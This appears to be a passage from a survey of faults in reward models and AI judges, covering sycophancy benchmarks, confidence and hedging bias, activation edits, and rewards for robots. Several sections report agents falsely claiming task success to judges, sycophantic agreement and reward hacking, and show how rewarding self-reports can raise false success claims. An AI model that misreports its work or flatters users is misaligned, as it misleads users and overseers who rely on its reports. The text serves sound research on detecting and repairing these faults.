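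The newest models in the test included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, so the test doesn't cover models released later in 2026. It also doesn't estimate how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use, because the messages were written to provoke it. The AI grader agreed with human verdicts about 92% of the time, which is close enough to trust the wide spread between models but not small differences. The lowest rates show that sycophancy isn't inevitable in a model trained on preferences, but not whether those models had better reward models or some other safeguard.

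### Reversing the user's stance

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measure sycophancy without needing a correct answer or an AI grader. They ask a question twice with the same facts and reverse only the user's stance. After the question "Do video games make kids smarter?", for instance, one version adds that it is certainly the case and the other that it is certainly not. The model must answer with a single word. The score is

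$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{user leans yes}) + \tau}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{user leans no}) + \tau}$$

where each probability is the share of questions that the model answers with yes, and τ is one millionth, which prevents division by zero. If a model says yes to 80% of the questions when the user leans yes and 40% when the user leans no, S is 0.30. A model that ignores the user's stance scores 0, and one that tends to contradict the user has a negative score.

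Researchers tested six models on 500 questions from each of three datasets, varying how certain the user sounded and how the user phrased the hint.

| Task | Lowest average score | Highest average score |
|---|---|---|
| Judging who was wrong in a personal conflict | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.13 | Mistral Large 3, 0.52 |
| Choosing the better of two answers | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.25 | Mistral Large 3, 1.35 |
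| Answering contested yes/no questions | Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.06 | Gemma 3 4B, 0.66 |

The models generally agreed with the user more when the user sounded more certain. Instructions such as "Consider that it's certainly A" had the most consistent effect, while questions usually had a much smaller one. Telling the models not to be sycophantic did not reliably work, and it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic.

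The sign of S is easier to interpret than its size. Mistral's highest score was 5.97, which is possible only if it never chose answer A when the user leaned against it. A single exception among 500 questions would have kept the score below 2.7. If τ had been one thousandth instead of one millionth, the same behaviour would have scored about 3. The score also depends on which answer counts as the reference. If the user's stance raises the share of "yes" answers from 80% to 90%, S is 0.05 when the formula counts "yes" answers and 0.30 when it counts "no" answers.

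A more basic objection is that a confident statement can be evidence. If a user is certain about the name of their own street, a sensible listener should believe them. Bhalla and Gligorić reply that their hints contain no facts or arguments, only a degree of confidence. That reply is persuasive for contested questions, where an anonymous user's certainty is weak evidence about the answer, but less persuasive where the user might have information the model lacks.

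### How well agreement fits the robot cases

SWAY tests a chatbot's answers, but the same reversal can test a reward model. Comparing one answer's score under two different messages isn't enough, because preference pairs compare answers to the same message and leave the general level of scores for each message undetermined. The test therefore needs two answers and two messages:

$$\Delta = \big[R(x^+, y_1) - R(x^+, y_0)\big] - \big[R(x^-, y_1) - R(x^-, y_0)\big]$$

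Answer y₁ argues for yes and y₀ for no, while the user leans yes in message x⁺ and no in message x⁻. The subtraction inside each bracket removes any score difference that comes from the message alone. Both brackets compare the same two answers, so subtracting one bracket from the other removes any preference for an answer's quality, length or tone that is the same for both messages. If the reward adds a bonus b for agreement, Δ equals 2b. The answers should argue their case without addressing the user, because "you're right" makes no sense as a reply to someone who said the opposite.

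This would measure the reward for agreement separately from the reward for correctness, which the comparisons by Sharma and colleagues and by Shapira and colleagues could not do. They compared false answers that agree with the user with true answers that disagree, so the two rewards favoured opposite answers. A reward model could score the correction higher on every prompt and still give agreement a bonus, provided that it rewarded correctness more. The 30–40% of prompts on which the reward favours agreement are therefore those where the bonus outweighs the reward for correctness, and the bonus may be present on many others.

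Comparing two wrong answers is like comparing two failed attempts at the drawer. If a user thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a reward that prefers the answer "Sydney" to "Melbourne" gives credit for agreement, because both answers are wrong and the task state is the same. In that respect, a reward for sycophancy resembles one that tracks the agent, except that it would no longer favor "Sydney" if the user had suggested Melbourne. The nearest robot counterpart is a reward that checks only whether the arm's movement suits the instruction, but the instruction is a proper part of the robot's task, unlike the user's mistaken belief, which is not part of the question being answered.

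The source of the error often differs too. In the simulated robot tasks, the labels followed the true reward, but the reward model still learned the wrong features. With sycophancy, the labels may be wrong, because a false answer convinced the rater or the rater liked being agreed with. Collecting more labels from the same people would then reinforce the error.

The contrast is only partial, though, because users are often right, and then a correct label favours the answer that agrees. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on a dataset with many valid claims could learn a general link between agreement and reward. Agreement would then be a coinciding cue, like the dashboard light, and adding correctly labelled examples in which the user is wrong should weaken the link. To find out how much each source contributes, someone could train the same reward model twice,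 once on the original labels and once with the labels corrected wherever the user's claim is false, and compare the two values of Δ.

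## Confidence and an agent's own report of its work

A reward for stated confidence depends only on how the answer is presented, while a sycophantic reward also depends on the user's message. The confidence reward is therefore closer to a reward for a robot's pose. It is also easy to isolate, because a researcher can add "Confidence: 9" to the end of an answer without changing another word.

### A number at the end of the answer

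Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models on pairs of answers from RewardBench. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached random high scores (7 to 10) or low scores (0 to 3) to the answers. Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair.

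High confidence can deserve credit only when the answer is good. A preference for high confidence among the worse answers is therefore the clearer sign that a reward tracks the agent instead of the task, although some of those answers may be less helpful rather than false.

Leng and colleagues tested whether the policy picks up this preference by training a Llama model twice on the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. One run used an ordinary reward model, and the other used one retrained to prefer high confidence scores on good answers and low confidence scores on bad ones. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. A model with 90% stated confidence and 70% accuracy has an error of 0.2.

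On a set of common-sense questions, the error was 0.22 with the ordinary reward model and 0.12 with the retrained one, while accuracy was about 77% in both runs. The retrained reward model gave a lower error on all six question sets when the policy answered without reasoning first. With the ordinary reward model, the policy gave a right answer a higher confidence score than a wrong one about half the time, which is no better than chance.

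Training on prompts that never asked for a confidence score had a less consistent effect. Compared with the starting model, calibration error fell on four of the six sets and rose on two.

### Hedges and assertive wording

More recent tests express confidence in words instead of numbers. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of right and wrong answers. They argue that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong one. All five reward models they tested scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained the hedge.

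The best reward models prefer high confidence somewhat more on questions they can judge correctly. The correlation ranged from zero for the older DeBERTa model to 0.35 for a second-generation Skywork model.

In the JudgeBiasBench results above, assertive wording reversed 6–28% of reward models' correct judgments. Zhou and colleagues also tested language models that write out a verdict, and their rates varied more. The rate was 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.4% for Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a small model trained specifically to judge. The effect also depended on the judging method in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), where assertive wording shifted the probability of a verdict by up to 14 percentage points with one method and by at most 2 with another.

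There is some reason to prefer unhedged answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%. A judge with no other information about two answers should therefore favour the unhedged one. But hedging is a weak signal of error, since three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Rewarding confidence would weaken the signal further, because a policy penalised for hedging can learn to leave hedges out of its wrong answers.

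### What the judge receives

An agent that works on a computer leaves a transcript, which has the form

$$o_1,\ (t_1, a_1),\ o_2,\ (t_2, a_2),\ \ldots,\ o_n$$

Here each o is something the environment returned, such as a web page or a file's contents, each t is the agent's stated reasoning, and each a is an action, such as a click or a message to the user. A judge model receives the instruction and some version of this transcript, then decides whether the agent succeeded. Developers can use the verdict as a reward or to select runs for further training.

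Only the observations come from outside the agent. The reasoning and the closing message are the agent's own account. A click really happens, but it shows only that the agent clicked, just as a pull shows only that the robot's arm moved. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, build this distinction into a system that checks agents' work. They call the agent's completion message "asserted" evidence, while a file read or a screenshot taken after the action can be "attested" evidence. Asserted evidence can suggest what to check, but it can't by itself establish that the agent met a requirement.

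### Judges compared with experts

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested how well judges do this job. It used 1,302 runs by agents built on four language models, on 351 web tasks such as shopping, posting on forums and managing IT records. Six experts reviewed the runs and decided whether each had succeeded. On a sample that two experts labelled, the two agreed 89.3% of the time.

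The highest precision among the 12 judges, meaning the share of accepted runs that succeeded, was 69.8%, from a judge based on GPT-4o. This is still much better than accepting every run. On one of the five sets of tasks, experts counted about 38% of all runs as successes, and the same judge's precision was 70%. The expert labels contain errors too. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that the benchmark counts as successes and rejected 8.

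Some of the judges' errors came from relying on the agent's account of its own work. In one run, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and accepted the run. In another, the user asked for the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened an item from the first row but described it as the right one, and the judge accepted the description because it had no screenshot to check. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) likewise warns that an agent's stated reasoning can mislead judges, so they need to check its claims against observable evidence.

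A third error had a different cause. A user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal, and the agent put it in the cart and reported that it had found the product. The judge wrote that the agent had bought the cereal, though the agent had not claimed this. Lù and colleagues don't report how common each kind of error was.

A judge based on GPT-4o mini had a precision of 60.7% when given only the agent's reasoning and actions. Adding a screenshot of the final page raised this to 64.5%, while adding a text description of the page's structure instead raised it to 61.5%. Either the final page often lacked the decisive evidence, or the judge made little use of it.

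### A booking that never went through

Suppose a user asks an agent to make a restaurant reservation for two at 7 pm on Friday. The agent fills in the form, clicks "Book" and tells the user that the reservation is made. But a script on the page has failed to load, so the website never submits the form. The table compares this run with one in which the agent does exactly the same things and the form is submitted.

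| Input to the judge | Form goes through | Form never submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Closing message | "Your table is booked" | The same |
| Stated reasoning | "I clicked Book, so the task is done" | The same |
| List of actions | Fills in the fields, clicks "Book" | The same |
| Screenshot before the click | Completed form | The same |
| Screenshot after the click | Confirmation page with a booking number | Completed form, still on the screen |
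| Restaurant's records | New booking for two, Friday, 7 pm | No new booking |

A judge that receives only the first four inputs can't tell the runs apart, however capable it is. Adding the screenshot after the click would usually be enough, but some websites might show a thank-you page before storing the booking. In that case, only the restaurant's records would show whether the booking was stored.

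Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows how easily a test can miss this problem. The experiment inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A judge that received only the request and the final reply flagged 34–76% of runs with faults that left the reply unchanged. This looks like partial success, but the judge flagged the original, correct runs equally often because its input was identical. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the two rates:

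$$D = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty run}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{original run})$$

D was zero for this judge. It rose to 0.69 when the judge received every step but had to assess only the reply, and to 1.00 when the judge had to check each step. The support desk was a simple, scripted environment, so real transcripts may be harder to check.

The booking example also allows the opposite test, in which the form stays unsubmitted but the closing message changes to "The form did not go through". A judge that can see the restaurant's records should give both versions the same score for completing the task. If a developer also wants to reward honesty, the second message deserves extra credit under that separate requirement. A judge without the records should score the second message lower, because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure.

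### Removing the narration

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared judges that saw the agent's words with judges that did not. The agent's runs came from tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which a program compares the final database with the one the task requires. In 616 of 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by claiming success and did not admit any failure. These false successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks but 3% in telecom support, where the simulated user could check the outcome independently.

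The table shows how often each judge rated a true success as more complete than a false one, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Judge | Full transcript | No closing message | User requests and tool outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

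Removing the closing message raised the average from 0.53 to 0.56, and removing all the agent's language raised it to 0.54. With only about 200 runs, differences this small could be due to chance. The judges did badly even when they couldn't rely on anything the agent said.

Advani nevertheless blames confident closing language. Three judges rated failed runs as more complete when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison holds the outcome fixed, as the drawer test does. But the judges also gave the first group higher ratings when they saw only the user's requests and the tool outputs, so the closing message can't be the whole explanation. The tool outputs may also differ between the groups, for example if an agent that admits failure has passed the case to a human.

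Some of the false successes may also contain true statements. A run fails if the final database differs from the required one, so an agent could accurately report a refund it should not have made.

A simple classifier trained on word frequencies in the closing messages of labelled runs separated true from false successes with a score of about 0.83 on new tasks. The score fell below 0.70 when the classifier was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, so it had partly learned the vocabulary of each business.

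### Inspecting the final state

Giving a judge access to the environment has a larger effect. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had the same models judge runs from the transcript alone and then with tools for searching the web or inspecting a replay of the final environment. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. For GPT-5 mini, the gain was 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but only 2 on database tasks. Judges with tools could also take more steps before deciding, so access to the environment may not account for the whole gain. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, which is higher than GPT-5 mini's score with them.

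Sun and colleagues let their verifier choose what to inspect, such as the current screen, a file or a database. On Android phone tasks, it accepted 7.7% of failed runs, compared with 15.4% for a judge that worked from recorded observations. Part of this improvement came from the 18% of runs on which it gave no verdict, which the comparison counts as rejections. Access to the final state helps only if the check looks for the right thing, since another method, in which a model writes a program to check that state, accepted 16.9% of failed runs.

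Even checks written by a benchmark's designers can be wrong. In AgentRewardBench, such checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts judged successful. One required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an analysis that traced 98 of 413 failures by a strong agent to criteria that the instruction either did not state or contradicted.

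### What a self-report is worth

An agent's report of its own work is useful evidence of whether it succeeded. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested three agents that control robots by writing code and end each attempt by stating whether it succeeded. They reported success in 88–98% of their successful attempts and in 15–34% of their failures. If half of all attempts succeed, a claim of success raises the probability that the attempt succeeded from 50% to between 74% and 87%, depending on the agent. A report can also help a judge find what to check, for instance by giving a booking number.

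A missing report is weaker evidence of failure. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a model controlling a simulated robot reached its goal in 399 episodes but never reported this in 201 of them. A judge that required a report would reject about half of these successes.

Training on a reward that depends on the agent's report can make the report less informative. Suppose an agent succeeds and says so in 50% of runs, fails but claims success in 10%, and admits failure in 40%. If a claim of success earns 3 points and an admission of failure earns 0, the reweighting formula at β = 1 changes these shares to 81%, 16% and 3%. The agent now admits only 17% of its failures, down from 80%, even though its success rate has risen and its claims of success are still right five times out of six. On a task the agent can never complete, the same reward would raise false claims from, say, 20% of runs to 83%.

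## Looking inside reward models: saliency, probes and edits to activations

Comparing scores can show that a reward rises with an empty pull or a confident closing message, but it can't show what inside the reward model causes the rise, which anyone repairing the model also needs to know. Researchers can use a saliency map to trace a score back to parts of the input. They can use a probe to look for a property in the model's *activations*, the numbers each layer passes to the next. They can also edit the activations and check whether the score changes.

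### What a saliency map can suggest

Gradient maps, which Tien and colleagues used, colour each part of the input by how sensitive the reward model's score is to small changes in it. To make an occlusion map, which is cruder, a researcher blurs one patch of the image at a time and records how much the score changes.

In 2020, Michaud and colleagues used both in what they believed was the first attempt to interpret learned rewards this way. They trained reward networks to predict the true reward at each step of an expert's play, so biased labels could not explain any errors.

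In a small grid task, an agent earns a point for covering a goal block in one of two corners. One network scored each move from two images, taken before and after it. The correct rule requires both, because the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent is on top of it. But the saliency map was bright almost only in the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network gave a point whenever no goal block was visible.

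They tested the guess on images that would never occur in the game. With the goal block deleted, the network gave almost 1 point, although the agent had reached nothing. With two goal blocks, it gave almost 0 when the agent covered one. The score fell well below zero when the grid held many blocks, so they had to correct the guess. The network was evidently penalising visible blocks rather than rewarding their absence, which the map alone could not have shown. This fault is nearly the reverse of agent-tracking, because the score hardly seemed to depend on the agent's position.

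In the maps for two Atari games, the ball's position mattered most in Breakout, as it should, but the score display mattered most in Seaquest. Seaquest updates its display at the moment of a reward, so the network only had to detect that the digits had changed, whereas Breakout updates its display one step later. Hiding the display made the Seaquest rewards much noisier but left the Breakout rewards unchanged, as the maps had suggested.

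The effect on behaviour was harder to predict. With the display visible, a policy trained on the learned Seaquest reward earned 41% as many points as one trained on the true reward. With the display hidden, both policies earned fewer points, but the first earned 58% as many as the second, even though its reward had lost its main cue. Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency maps give equal weight to all changes in the reward, including changes that don't affect the best policy, such as doubling every reward, and changes that do, such as swapping the rewards of the best and second-best outcomes. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and altered inputs to test them.

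### Why a bright arm proves little

Some saliency maps don't depend on what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes testing for this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and drawing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing anything the network learned. Plain gradients passed, but two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps mostly traced edges in the image. A robot arm has long, sharp edges, so a method with this flaw could highlight the arm whatever the reward model had learned.

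Even if a map passes this check, the arm can appear bright when the reward model tracks only the drawer. The gripper is at the handle just when the drawer starts to move, so blurring that part of the picture hides both the gripper and the edge of the drawer, which the model needs. Many maps also show only the size of an effect and not its direction, so the arm could even be lowering the score.

A saliency map that is dark over the arm doesn't show that the reward ignores the arm either. Suppose a reward gives 1 point if the arm makes the opening motion or the drawer opens. In a video of a success, blurring either the arm or the drawer alone leaves the score unchanged, because the other is still enough for the point. Both are therefore dark on the map, even though the arm would get full reward for making the motion without opening the drawer. Gradient maps have a further problem when the model's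 last step is a logistic function. The gradient is then proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the score, so the whole map is about 13 times fainter at a score of 0.98 than at 0.5.

A saliency map is more informative when it comes from a failed attempt in which the gripper closes far from the handle. If the map still highlights the gripper, contact with the drawer can't be the reason, although the reward may depend on whether the gripper is holding anything. Changing the object while leaving the arm alone is a more direct test, which Luo and colleagues ran with their re-rendered frames. After mapping the Reacher reward, Tien and colleagues also removed the suspect inputs before concluding that those inputs were at fault.

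### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues work with activations instead of pixels. They take the final-layer activations at the last token of an answer, a long list of numbers h from which the reward model computes its score. They average these lists over answers that have some property, do the same for matching answers that lack it, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p, and the product p·h measures how strongly an answer shows the property. To remove the property, they subtract that component:

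$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

In many reward models, the score is a weighted sum w·h plus a constant. The edited score is then

$$r_{\text{null}} = r - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

An edit is stronger evidence than a probe alone because its effect depends on w·p. A probe may measure a property perfectly while w·p is zero. The model then represents the property but doesn't use it in the score, so removing the direction doesn't change the score.

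For the drawer task, the direction representing arm movement should come from comparing failed pulls with idle arms, because the drawer stays shut in both. A direction built by comparing successful pulls with idle arms would mix the arm's movement with the drawer's opening, so removing it would take away reward for both.

Even with good examples, an edit can remove credit for the task, because the directions that represent the arm's motion and the open drawer may overlap inside the model. Suppose the score is the activation's component along the drawer direction, and the motion direction overlaps with it by 0.9 (the cosine of the angle between them). An open drawer adds 1 point and the motion adds 0.9. Removing the motion direction reduces the credit for motion to zero, but it also reduces the credit for the open drawer to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. With an overlap of 0.3, the motion would have added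 only 0.3 points, and the drawer would keep 0.91 after the edit. In this example, a larger overlap means that the original model gives more credit for motion and that the edit removes more of the credit for the drawer.

### Length and hedging compared with agreement

Removing one direction reduced the length bias fairly well. In the school mathematics test, the Allen Institute's 8-billion-parameter reward model chose correct answers over wrong ones 81% of the time when the correct answers were concise and 56% when they were wordy. After the edit, the rates were 82% and 76%. The old DeBERTa model's rate for wordy correct answers fell from 84% to 47%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so its earlier score had reflected a preference for length rather than skill at mathematics.

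The edit had a similar effect on hedging. Before the edit, adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Afterwards, it changed accuracy by less than 4 points. On all four sets of questions, each of the five edited models usually preferred the direct answer when it had judged the question correctly. When it had judged the question wrongly, it usually preferred the hedged answer, except in two of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

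A third edit targeted labels of low, medium or high confidence at the end of an answer. In the Qwen-based Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, it raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In the Llama-based Skywork model, the same edit lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while a half-strength edit left it at 0.35. The Llama-based model's preference for confidence apparently contained more information about correctness, which the full edit removed.

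For agreement, the user's message ends with "I think the answer is" and a suggestion. One group of answers repeats the suggestion, and the other gives a different answer. Fein and colleagues tested the edit on questions that the reward model judged correctly without a suggestion, where a wrong suggestion can only do harm, and on questions that it misjudged without one, where a correct suggestion can help.

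| Reward model and questions | Accepts a wrong suggestion: before, after | Accepts a correct suggestion: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen-based 8B, on BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks) | 36.5%, 16.0% | 57.0%, 16.8% |
| Allen Institute, Llama-based 8B, on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.6%, 88.7% | 96.3%, 27.6% |
| Average of five models on four sets | 44%, 38% | 51%, 27% |

The last row is calculated from the published rates. Acceptance of wrong suggestions fell in 17 of the 20 combinations, so the edit usually had some of its intended effect. But on average, it removed more than four percentage points of helpful agreement for each point of harmful agreement.

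Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a reward model that ignored all suggestions would never accept a wrong one but also couldn't use a correct one to fix its own mistake. The Allen Institute model's result on mathematics is worse than this trade-off, because the model became more likely to accept wrong suggestions and less likely to accept correct ones. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares a direction with useful signals. That could explain the lost help, but it doesn't obviously explain why the model accepted more wrong suggestions.

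They also trained simple classifiers on the activations. For length, the classifiers scored 0.84 to 1.00, where guessing would give 0.5. Removing one direction lowered the scores to between 0.51 and 0.77. Classifiers for distinguishing agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a correct one scored only 0.49 to 0.77 before any removal. That task is harder, though, because it requires knowing the answer to the question, while detecting length doesn't.

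The edits lowered general accuracy modestly. Removing together the directions for position in a list, length, hedging and stated confidence reduced average accuracy on the newer RewardBench 2 benchmark from 70.1% to 69.3%. The Allen Institute model lost 1.9 points.

The length direction does not carry over to every kind of prompt. For open-ended requests, Fein and colleagues built a new direction from the longest and shortest answers to each request. Those answers may also differ in how much information they contain, so this direction is weaker evidence about length alone than the one from mathematics.

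### What length and sycophancy may share

Repairing one fault at a time makes sense if each has its own cause. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that two faults, length and sycophancy, are connected. They trained small networks on a reward model's activations to estimate whether a high-scoring answer was good or exploited a weakness in the reward.

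The activations separated good answers from exploits much better than the reward scores did. In a test with 500 good answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards, the average reward was 0.91 for the good answers and 0.89 for the exploits. The detector's average estimated probability that an answer was good was 0.89 for the good answers and 0.21 for the exploits.

Detectors trained on either length exploits or sycophancy also worked on the other, scoring 0.75 to 0.77. Detectors tested on the fault they were trained on scored only slightly higher, at 0.79 to 0.82. Transfer to or from test gaming in code was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62.

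So length and sycophancy exploits seem to leave similar traces in a reward model, but these scores don't measure how much their representations overlap. Sycophantic answers may also tend to be longer. The detectors could also have learned to recognise who wrote each answer, because the good answers came from a preference dataset and a model trained to find exploits wrote the others. The discriminators in adversarial imitation had the same kind of shortcut when the expert's gripper was a different colour. Detecting authorship is a realistic concern for reward models, since Fein and colleagues found that rewards correlate weakly with how typical an answer is of particular language models.

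A repair for one fault can affect the other. When Beigi and colleagues used the sycophancy detector to reduce suspicious rewards during training, average answer length fell from 347 to 178 tokens, almost as low as the 162 they got with the length detector. The length detector reduced sycophancy from 72% to 42%, and the sycophancy detector reduced it to 38%.

The side effect can also be harmful. Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty while training a small Llama model on a Skywork reward. The answers got shorter, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared when they trained it without the penalty. Anyone who repairs one fault should therefore measure the others again. Fein and colleagues' edits still suggest that length and sycophancy are separate faults, since removing one direction worked much better for length than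 for agreement.

### Splitting a score into features

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for suspicious features without choosing them in advance. It first reconstructs a reward from the difference between a chatbot's answers before and after training, so it examines what the chatbot seems to have been optimised for, not the original reward model. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then splits the score into a sum:

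$$\hat R = \sum_i \omega_i f_i + c$$

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, ωᵢ is its weight and c is a constant. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the answers that activate it most. The method flags a feature if it raises the reward on known exploits and its contribution there is at least two standard deviations above its usual level. *IR³* reports a precision above 90% in detecting exploits.

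This rule could easily miss an agent-tracking reward. Suppose one feature adds 3.6 points whenever the arm makes the opening motion, as in the two-feature model, and nothing otherwise. If a share q of the ordinary videos contains that motion, the feature's contribution to an empty pull is above average by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

standard deviations. In an archive where 90% of the videos contain the motion, this is only 0.33. The rule would flag the feature only if fewer than a fifth of the videos contained it. Robot archives consist mostly of successes, so the feature would look normal. Comparing empty pulls with idle arms would reveal it immediately.

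### Holding neurons at their usual values

In April 2026, Shinoda and colleagues published a method that edits individual neurons throughout a reward model while it scores answers, without retraining it. The method targets length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type and the share of words repeated from the question. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they calculated how strongly each neuron's activation correlated with each feature. They selected the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations and set their activations to the median values from those examples.

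The edit changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.085% of those in FsfairX, mostly in the early layers. The table compares this edit with a much simpler repair, which subtracts a thousandth of a point for every character in the answer.

| Accuracy | No repair | Edited neurons | Length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, RewardBench | 89.0% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| GRM, RM-Bench overall | 68.0% | 68.6% | 68.9% |
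| GRM, RM-Bench Hard | 45.7% | 47.6% | 51.3% |
| FsfairX, RewardBench | 86.7% | 86.8% | 89.7% |
| FsfairX, RM-Bench overall | 71.3% | 71.2% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX, RM-Bench Hard | 49.8% | 49.0% | 59.6% |

The edit hardly lowers overall accuracy, but it doesn't fix much either. On the Hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the richer style, GRM improved by about 2 points and FsfairX got slightly worse. The length penalty helped more on these comparisons, but it lowered FsfairX's accuracy on the Easy ones from 88% to 82%, while the edit raised it slightly. Shinoda and colleagues say their method avoids such trade-offs, which is broadly true, but partly because the edit changes so little.

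Results after training were somewhat better. Shinoda and colleagues used the reward models to label preference pairs and trained two chatbots on the labels. The edit raised the length-adjusted win rate by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points in all four combinations of reward model and chatbot. It isn't clear that less bias caused this, because FsfairX preferred the longer answer in 63% of pairs both with and without the edit.

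The selection of neurons is also questionable because it relies on correlations in ordinary answers. Holding a neuron fixed may therefore remove information about an answer's content as well as its length. It would be better to choose neurons by comparing answers with the same substance. The study did not cover agreement or stated confidence.

### An order of work

Counterfactual pairs should come first because they are the only tool here that directly measures agent-tracking. If, across varied scenes, a clip of the arm pulling on nothing scores no higher than an equally long clip of the arm idle, there is no agent-tracking to locate, even if the arm is bright on a saliency map.

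If the pairs show a gap, the internal tools can help find its cause. If a saliency map suggests that the model responds to the gripper, new pairs that change only the gripper can test that. Researchers can then build a direction from some of the pairs, remove it from the model's activations, and score the remaining pairs again. This should shrink the gap between empty pull and idle arm without shrinking the gap between success and empty pull. As a control, removing a random direction would show how much an edit unrelated to the arm changes the scores. If the intended edit does no better than the control, the cause has not been found.

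The last step is to train policies on the original and the repaired reward from the same starting point. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers can't show whether a repair removed a bias, moved it to another feature or went too far, even if the testers know the true reward. None of the 30 published repair methods they surveyed reported enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. For language models, they recommend testing with at least two starting policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. For the drawer, the researchers would count successes, empty pulls and wrong drawers separately, and check whether the repair had introduced rewards for anything new, such as shaking the handle.

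## Attempts to remove the agent from the reward

Withholding information about the robot's arm from the reward model can both repair the reward and test whether it relied on the arm. If the robot then behaves better, the reward probably did, but most methods that remove the arm also change other things that could explain the improvement. Other repairs, such as relabelling videos, adding recorded failures or re-rendering the scene, leave the arm visible to the reward model.

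### Painting out the hand

Videos of people doing housework are plentiful, so researchers often use them to train rewards for robots. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ag2Manip* that such rewards come to depend on the human hand. A model trained on videos of people lifting cups may respond to the rising hand whether or not the cup is in it. The team therefore removed the people from Epic-Kitchens, a large collection of cooking videos. One network finds the person in each frame, and another replaces the person with a guess at the background.

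They then trained an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, to give similar numbers to frames that are close together in time. The robot receives a picture of the finished task, and its reward rises as the encoding of the current scene approaches the encoding of that picture.

The second part of the system replaces the robot with a floating sphere during training. The sphere moves freely until it comes near a spot where a separate grasp detector has found a workable grip. It then attaches to the object and learns what forces to apply. Afterwards, the system converts the sphere's path into movements of a real arm.

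Li and colleagues tested this on 24 simulated tasks, running each nine times. The table compares it with R3M, an earlier encoder, trained here on the same videos but with the people still visible.

| | All tasks | Push a drawer shut | Pull a drawer open | Pick up a cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M, people visible | 11.1% | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| People hidden, ordinary arm control | 43.5% | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
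| People hidden, sphere and grasp detector | 78.7% | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of hiding people, and they show a gain of 32 percentage points, but no run combined the sphere with an encoder trained on visible people. The R3M reward may have followed the hand's movement, or an encoder trained on human hands may work poorly on pictures of a metal gripper. Hiding the agent would help in either case, so the gain does not show which explanation is right.

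In the drawer task, a reward computed from images without the arm can't help the robot find the handle. The drawer stays still until something grips the handle, so the image stays the same however close the gripper gets. Leaving the hand visible didn't solve this, since R3M also failed, and the grasp detector had to provide that guidance. Even the full system failed in all nine runs of the button-pressing task, because a pressed button looks almost the same as an unpressed one.

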